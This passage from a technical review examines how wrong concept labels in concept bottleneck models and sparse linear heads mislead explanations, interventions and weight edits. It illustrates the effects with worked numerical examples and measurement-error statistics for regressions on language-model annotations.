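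The crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues offers a rough check on this effect, because the winning method uses SigLIP to choose its labels. For a vision transformer, the method's labels had an average correlation of 0.30 when SigLIP was also used to determine whether the concept was present, and 0.15 when people made that judgment. The SigLIP-based correlation was therefore about twice the human-based one, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 times for the other four methods. We would expect this if using the same model for labeling and evaluation raised the method's score, but the difference is small and didn't appear for ResNet-50. The method also came first when only people judged, so using SigLIP in the evaluation doesn't explain its lead.

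Human judgments have the opposite problem, because independent mistakes make good labels look bad. If raters misjudge 13% of the 1,000 photographs at random, as the crowd workers did, they recognize about 43 of the 50 dogs but also report dogs in about 124 photographs without one. The correct label "dog" then gets an F1 of 0.40, the same as "animal" gets from perfect raters. Oikarinen and colleagues reduce this problem by using the known error rate to combine several answers. Their most accurate version also starts from SigLIP's estimate, so the judgment again depends partly on a model.

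Generating new inputs creates a different problem, because the concept list then has missing labels by design. An evaluator might generate 50 images of dogs and use an existing dataset as the images without dogs, although some of those do contain dogs. Evaluators usually respond by choosing scores that missing labels don't affect, such as inverse AUC, but these scores can't detect a label that is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real images that people have judged, then combining the two into F1.

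Delisle and Tan use a different model as the judge, which removes the most direct form of circularity, but models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes. Agreement among three describing models, which Kim and colleagues use as a sign of reliability, can reflect shared mistakes for the same reason. One expert in their study read the models' shared descriptions before the texts and later had to reverse three decisions.

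Synthetic data can remove the need for an annotator, as it did for the oracle head. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It matches each autoencoder unit to the most similar true feature and computes precision, recall and F1 by comparing when the two are active. But the true features are random vectors with no everyday meaning, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would name them correctly.

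## How a wrong label changes what is read from the head

Metrics such as correlation and F1 measure how well a label fits its feature. How much a bad fit matters to someone reading an explanation also depends on the feature's weight and on what else the feature responds to. In a linear head this is easy to calculate, because each feature contributes only its value times its weight to a class score. The calculations below that cite no source use invented numbers for illustration.

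### The share of a score that the names carry

Suppose that every feature has mean zero and variance one over the images. Let $r_j$ be the correlation between feature $z_j$ and the concept $c_j$ in its label, which is standardized too. Any such feature splits into two parts,

$$z_j = r_j\, c_j + \sqrt{1-r_j^2}\; u_j$$

where the remainder $u_j$ has variance one and no correlation with $c_j$. It contains whatever the name leaves out, such as noise, the background or another concept. The class score is then

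$$s = b + \sum_j w_j r_j\, c_j + \sum_j w_j\sqrt{1-r_j^2}\; u_j$$

A reader who trusts the labels attributes both sums to the named concepts, although only the first belongs to them. If all the concepts and remainders are uncorrelated with one another, their variances add up, and the names carry this share of the score's variance across images:

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j^2 r_j^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The table applies this to a class with five features and weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The last two rows drop the assumption that the remainders are uncorrelated.

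| Case | Share carried by the names |
|---|---|
| Every $r$ is 0.9 | 81% |
| The same, but 0.3 for the feature with the smallest weight | 78% |
| The same, but 0.3 for the feature with the largest weight | 49% |
| Every $r$ is 0.9, and the two largest features have the same remainder | 71% |
| Every $r$ is 0.9, and all five features have the same remainder | 50% |

Because the formula squares the weights, the feature with the largest weight accounts for 44% of the variance and the one with the smallest accounts for 4%. Someone with time to check only one label should therefore check the label of the feature with the largest weight.

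In the last two rows, the remainders share a hidden cause, such as the background. If the two largest features both respond slightly to water, their remainders add $2 w_1 w_2 (1-r^2)$, or about 0.30, to a total variance of 2.25. If all five do, water explains as much of the score as the five named concepts together, even though each label has a correlation of 0.9 with its feature. This is because water moves all five contributions in the same direction, while the concepts vary independently and partly cancel out. If the two largest weights had opposite signs, the water's effects would partly cancel and the names' share would rise to 94%. So checking each label by itself can't show how much of the score the names explain.

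On a single image, $r_j^2 w_j z_j$ is the best linear estimate of how much of a feature's contribution is attributable to the concept it is named after. If a feature called "red head" has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, its contribution is 2.0. About 1.6 of that is attributable to the red head if $r_j$ is 0.9, and about 0.2 if $r_j$ is 0.3.

A correlation of 0.9 may be optimistic. When human raters judged the names of ResNet-50 neurons over the full range of activations, the best naming method averaged a correlation of only 0.19. If every feature in a head had that correlation, the names would account for less than 4% of the variance. Those were ordinary neurons that were named after the network was trained, and rater mistakes probably lowered the figure, so features trained to match a concept may have much higher correlations.

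The share also has no clear meaning if one feature's remainder is another feature's concept. Suppose the "long beak" feature responds partly to water, and the same head has a feature named "water". Then part of the "long beak" feature's contribution belongs under "water", but the explanation lists it under "long beak".

### Which features the fit selects

So far the features were given, but the elastic net chooses them, and it doesn't choose them for their labels. As its penalty weakens from the level at which every weight is zero, the first feature to enter a class is the one most correlated with that class. This correlation also has two parts:

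$$\text{corr}(z_j, y) = r_j\,\text{corr}(c_j, y) + \sqrt{1-r_j^2}\;\text{corr}(u_j, y)$$

Suppose that a feature labeled "long beak" has an $r$ of 0.9, that long beaks have a correlation of 0.4 with herons, and that the remainder is noise. The feature's correlation with herons is then 0.36. A second feature, labeled "curved claws", has an $r$ of only 0.3, and curved claws are unrelated to herons. But its remainder is the shoreline, which has a correlation of 0.5 with herons, so this feature's correlation with herons is 0.48 and it enters the head before "long beak", despite its worse label.

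Badly labeled features don't always have this advantage. If "long beak" had an $r$ of 0.3 and its remainder were noise, its correlation with herons would fall to 0.12 and the head would probably leave it out. *Applying the exposome concept in birth cohort research*, a review of methods for studying many environmental exposures at once, similarly notes that when two exposures both matter, an analysis will more readily find the one with less measurement error. A sparse fit therefore tends to drop badly labeled features with noisy remainders and keep those whose remainders predict the class. The ones it keeps are the most misleading, because their weight comes from the part the label doesn't describe.

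Concept training can make this worse by putting class information into the remainders. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports that models with an incomplete list of concepts tend to store the missing information in the concepts they have. In the extreme case of the "bird pizza" features, which detected species, $r$ is zero and the remainder almost determines the class.

Noisy training labels also seem to do the most damage where the weights are largest. When Park and colleagues flipped concept labels at random, about a quarter of the concepts accounted for most of the lost accuracy. For 189 of the 200 bird species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in this group. A likely reason is that rare attributes, which label noise probably affects most, are also the most useful for telling species apart. Flipping 40% of the labels also changed the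 weights. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" lost nearly all its influence and irrelevant concepts received large weights. This is similar to the 49% row of the table, where the label with the largest weight fails.

### Five labels or thirty

The chance of at least one wrong label also grows with the number of labels. Suppose that each label is either right or wrong, with a 0.764 probability of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance that all five labels for a class are right is then 26%. With thirty labels, about seven are wrong on average, and the chance that all are right is about 0.03%.

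The 26% only illustrates how quickly errors add up. The 0.764 behind it comes from the label-free bottleneck, where 76.4% of crowd ratings agreed that a phrase described a feature's ten strongest images. That figure doesn't establish how many labels were correct. Each concept had three raters, so it could arise if they unanimously approved about three quarters of the concepts and rejected the rest, or if one of the three dissented on about 70% of the concepts. The raters also saw none of the moderate values that the head uses, and the head doesn't pick features at random. The errors are probably not independent either, since GPT-3 wrote all the phrases and CLIP scored them all. Dependence wouldn't change the average of seven wrong labels in thirty, but it could raise the chance that all five are right to as much as 76%.

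A sparser head leaves fewer labels to check, but each label accounts for more of the explanation. With equal weights, one wrong label removes 20% of the named variance from a five-feature explanation and only 3% from a thirty-feature one. The expected loss is 23.6% in both cases, but at least 40% of the labels are wrong in 34% of five-feature explanations and in only 3% of thirty-feature ones. A sparser explanation is therefore riskier unless a person checks all of its labels, which the shorter list makes feasible.

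The label-free ImageNet head of Oikarinen and colleagues has 34,550 nonzero weights on about 4,500 concepts, so each concept affects nearly eight classes on average. One wrong label therefore appears in the explanations of several classes, and correcting it improves all of them.

### Correcting a concept score

Label errors do more harm when someone acts on them. For a linear head, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, write the effect of correcting concept $j$ from its predicted value $q_j$ to its true value $c_j$ as

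$$\Delta s = (c_j - q_j)\, w_j$$

The user finds $c_j$ by looking for the concept the label names, but the head learned $w_j$ for the feature. If the label is wrong, the correction can erase accurate evidence, which was the risk in setting "a hat" to zero on the photograph of a strainer.

De Santis and colleagues' model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, mainly because of a feature named "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set this feature to zero, the model switched to the correct diagnosis. This proves that the feature caused the error, but not that it detects such nests, because the diagnosis would have changed whatever the feature was named.

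Correcting a feature's value can make the prediction wrong even when every feature name is right. Suppose the correct class, heron, leads by 0.5 points, "water" is too high by 1 with a weight of 0.8, and "long beak" is too low by 1 with a weight of 0.9. The two errors nearly cancel, so correcting only "water" puts heron 0.3 points behind, while correcting both puts it 0.6 ahead.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often this happens on the bird photographs. Their models had 50 named concepts and a set of unnamed features that corrections don't change. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even in models trained to predict well once every concept was correct, the average loss rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. These increases were common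 but small. The worst increase averaged 0.0054 nats (the unit of the log loss), and the 91.2% counts increases as small as a hundred-millionth of a nat.

They also proved that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when the conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the new paper, had proposed for harmless leakage hold almost exactly. The harm occurs because the head learns to combine the named scores, mistakes included, with the unnamed features, and a correction changes only the named scores. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly explains that accuracy may fall because a correction to a leaky model inserts only the intended information.

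Verghese and colleagues added a training penalty for harmful steps, which reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%. Lai and colleagues tested the same penalty and questioned whether it improves the corrections. They separate the average loss after a correction into three parts:

$$\text{loss after} = \text{loss before} + \text{harm} - \text{gain}$$

Harm is the average increase in loss on images that a correction makes worse, counting all other images as zero, and gain is the average decrease on images that it improves. Harm can be low because a model ignores corrections, which also leaves no gain, or because its predictions were already poor. In all 80 sets of bird concepts, the penalty lowered harm but raised the loss, and almost all of that increase was present before any correction. In an experiment on breast ultrasound images with expert annotations, training against the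 worst-case correction reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced gain by more. A developer who compared the two training methods on harm alone would have chosen the less helpful one.

Both studies used human annotations as the true values, which further complicates the bird results. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew and Pastor, 2026) reports that the species-level labels these bottlenecks usually train on agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A user who corrects concepts by looking at the photograph may therefore often enter a different value from the one used in training. Some of the disagreements are annotators' mistakes, which users can also make.

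Noisy training labels also reduce the benefit of corrections. When Park and colleagues replaced every concept score with its true value, accuracy was 98.4% after training with 10% of labels flipped, 95.7% with 20% and 89.4% with 30%. Models trained on clean labels tolerated a few wrong corrections, but those trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different training objective makes concepts and corrections less sensitive to random flips. Annotation models make systematic errors, which may be harder to guard against than random ones.

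### Editing a weight

Suppose that in the earlier edit of "a green color", the developer raises the feature's weight by 0.3 for grasshoppers and lowers it by 0.3 for crickets. The difference between the two scores then changes by 0.6 times the feature's value. The developer expects a shift of 1.2 toward grasshopper on images two standard deviations greener than average. The average shift on those images is 1.08 if $r$ is 0.9, but only 0.36 if $r$ is 0.3. When $r$ is 0.3, images two standard deviations above average on the remainder, say, foliage, shift by 1.14.

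Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking each edit on validation data. This catches edits that lower accuracy overall, but a foliage edit will pass if most grasshoppers in the validation set sit on leaves. A better check would compare grasshoppers and crickets on the same backgrounds.

### Negative values and missing names

Both Oikarinen and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues write "NOT" before a concept to mark a negative value in explanations of single images, but a negative weight in diagrams of the head. A negative weight lowers the class score when the concept's value is positive and raises it when the value is negative.

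Reading a negative value as absence is especially risky for rare concepts. Suppose 5% of birds have a rosy breast. After standardization, a perfect yes-or-no detector would have a value of 4.36 on those birds and −0.23 on all others, and could never go lower. If "NOT a rosy breast" has a value of −1, at least 0.77 of that drop must come from something other than absence. The feature may measure a degree, such as how pink the picture is, or its remainder may be strongly negative. This can happen when a neuron's positive and negative values have different meanings.

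Missing names can mislead an auditor. Suppose an auditor checks whether a skin lesion classifier relies on skin tone and finds no mention of it in the five labels for a class. If the shared remainder in the last row of the table is skin tone, each feature has a correlation of 0.9 with its label and only 0.44 with skin tone, so every label looks good. But the class score has a correlation of 0.71 with skin tone, which accounts for half its variance. Deleting "skin tone" from the list of concepts might make this hidden reliance more likely, because models with incomplete lists tend to store the missing information elsewhere.

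An auditor should therefore record skin tone for a sample of images and test whether the score varies with it. A label that mentions an attribute is a good reason to investigate, as the word clouds for the toxicity models were, but the absence of such a label is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. A correlation between skin tone and the score doesn't prove bias, since the medical signs could differ between groups, so the auditor has to compare images with the same signs. This requires measuring those signs accurately.

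### Replacing features with annotated concepts

HypotheSAEs avoids the part of a feature that its label doesn't capture by replacing the feature with a language model's yes-or-no annotations of whether each text fits the label. The regression coefficients then refer to the label as worded, but annotation errors distort the coefficients.

Statisticians have long studied this problem. In the simplest case, an outcome depends on a true quantity $X$ with slope $\beta_X$, but researchers observe only $W = X + e$, where $e$ is random error unrelated to $X$. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in epidemiology, gives the standard result:

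$$\beta_W = \rho\,\beta_X, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the reliability of the measurement. If it is 0.7, a true slope of 1 shrinks to 0.7. This smaller slope is the right weight for prediction, because future annotations will contain the same noise, but it understates how much the concept itself matters.

With several concepts, the error can also spread to the others. Let $X$ have variance 1 and reliability 0.7, so that the error variance is $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. Add a second concept $V$, also with variance 1, which has no effect on the outcome, has a correlation of 0.5 with $X$ and contains no measurement error. As *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains, the same formula applies after conditioning on the other variables. Once $V$ is known, the remaining variance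 of $X$ is $1-0.5^2 = 0.75$, so the two slopes are

$$\beta_W = \frac{0.75}{0.75+0.43} \approx 0.64, \qquad \beta_V = 0.5\,(1-0.64) \approx 0.18$$

$V$ gets a positive slope because it provides information about $X$ that the noisy measurement lost. (In a logistic regression, such results hold only approximately, when the effect or the error is small.) In a large sample, a slope of 0.18 could easily be statistically significant, so an irrelevant name could count as a finding in HypotheSAEs. The skin tone audit has the same problem. If the auditor measures the medical signs with error and skin tone without it, skin tone can appear to affect the score when it doesn't.

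*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists the belief that measurement error only weakens associations as a common misperception. *Random measurement error* uses cardiovascular risk factors to show that even purely random errors can weaken an association, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged.

Errors in yes-or-no annotations can shrink a measured difference more than the simple formula suggests. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of texts and the annotator is right 90% of the time, whether or not the concept is present. The annotator then marks 14% of texts, and only 32% of the marked texts contain the concept. A true difference of 1 between texts with and without the concept shrinks to 0.32 between marked and unmarked texts.

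Labeling errors that depend on the outcome can make an unrelated feature look predictive. Suppose half of a set of restaurant reviews are good and half are bad, and 20% of each kind mention slow service. An annotator finds every mention but also wrongly marks 10% of the other bad reviews because of their tone. The annotator is still right on 96% of all reviews. Yet 58% of the marked reviews are bad, compared with 47% of the unmarked ones, so slow service falsely appears to predict a bad review.

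Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, give a general formula for this bias. A regression finds its coefficients by setting the average of some function $\psi$ to zero over the data. If $X^*$ is the true yes-or-no value and $\check X$ the annotation, the annotation shifts that average by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\check X - X^*)\,\{\psi(Y,1,W)-\psi(Y,0,W)\}\big]$$

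where $Y$ is the outcome and $W$ now stands for the other variables. The term in braces is the difference it makes to the equation whether the concept is present. High accuracy makes $\check X - X^*$ zero on most texts, but the average can still be far from zero if the errors occur where the difference is large. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar condition for training concept layers, with the network's activations in place of the term in braces.

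Wrong labels can have a large practical effect. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested regressions on language-model annotations and found a 30–38% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, compared with the 5% that the significance threshold should have ensured. Simply adding some human labels to the data didn't help.

### Correcting the regression

Using the human labels to estimate the annotator's errors does help. Prediction-powered inference, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews, does this. The simplest case is an average. Suppose the annotator marks a concept in 14% of 10,000 texts. Experts label a random 500 of these texts and find that the annotator's rate in this sample is nine percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 5%. The expert labels remove the bias from an estimate that is precise because it uses all 10,000 texts. For a regression, the method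 applies the same kind of correction to the equations that determine the coefficients.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a related method, design-based supervised learning, which also works when some texts are more likely than others to get an expert label. The researchers must know these probabilities, so they can't use whichever texts somebody has already labeled. Neither method makes assumptions about the annotator's errors, but both assume that the experts are right. That assumption would be hard to defend for the bird attributes, where even the human labels disagree.

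In *Large Language Model Hacking*, one correction method brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human annotations. But with 1,000, using only the human labels gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts. It also recommends combining annotations from repeated runs, which makes the errors smaller and closer to random but can't remove a mistake that every run makes.

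Egami and Shin's own method needs no expert labels. It combines at least three imperfect annotators and infers their error rates from how they agree and disagree. The annotators' errors must be independent after accounting for measured features of the text, so they may all do worse on difficult texts as long as those features capture the difficulty. If three language models all mistake foxes for dogs for a reason the features don't capture, the method can infer that the wrong label is correct. Egami and Shin provide statistical tests of this independence assumption and advise using models from different families.

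*Beyond Hard Labels* adds that keeping a language model's probabilities, instead of only its most likely answer, affects how precise the corrected estimates are. In a concept bottleneck, such probabilities can leak information about the class. They are safer in this regression because the human labels still determine what it estimates.

These corrections recover the relation between a concept and an outcome, but they don't fix the explanation of a head that still uses the original features.

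### The designs compared

The table lists where each design gets its labels, what the researchers checked and the main label error that could remain.

| Design | Source of the labels | What researchers checked | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse head on existing features (Wong and colleagues) | Synthetic pictures or word clouds, made after training | Whether people can predict the model from the pictures; whether adding a word changes the output | Meaning of moderate and low values |
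| Q-SENN (Norrenbrock and colleagues) | Attribute whose CLIP scores best match the feature | Rank of the chosen name by human bird attributes | A name even when no attribute fits |
| Concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | Human annotations | Concept accuracy against those annotations | Species-level labels that don't fit the photograph; leakage |
| Post-hoc bottleneck (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | Example images, often from another dataset | Oracle head on synthetic objects, by Schmalwasser and colleagues | Shift between datasets; vectors that mix concepts |
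| Label-free bottleneck (Oikarinen and colleagues) | GPT-3's phrases with CLIP's scores | Match to CLIP; crowd ratings of the ten strongest images | CLIP's own errors; class information in the scores |
| VLG-CBM (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model's phrases with a detector's boxes | Boxes against human bird attributes; random words, by De Santis and colleagues | Features that detect classes, because of how the pipeline assigns phrases |
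| Discover-then-Name (Rao and colleagues) | Word nearest to the autoencoder's dictionary vector | Ratings of 15 units; removal of background units | A name for every unit, including units without a clear meaning |
| M-CBM (De Santis and colleagues) | GPT-4.1's names and annotations | Annotation accuracy on bird attributes, 66–74%; random words | GPT-4.1's errors; features that differ from the original network's |
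| AnyBottle (Stammer and colleagues) | An agent that experiments on each unit | Accuracy against the teacher, but no systematic check of names | Wrong names for units that the head relies on |
| HypotheSAEs (Movva and colleagues) | GPT-4o's names, then yes-or-no annotations | Whether the names alone predict the outcome on new texts | Biased coefficients; names that predict the outcome but don't fit the unit |
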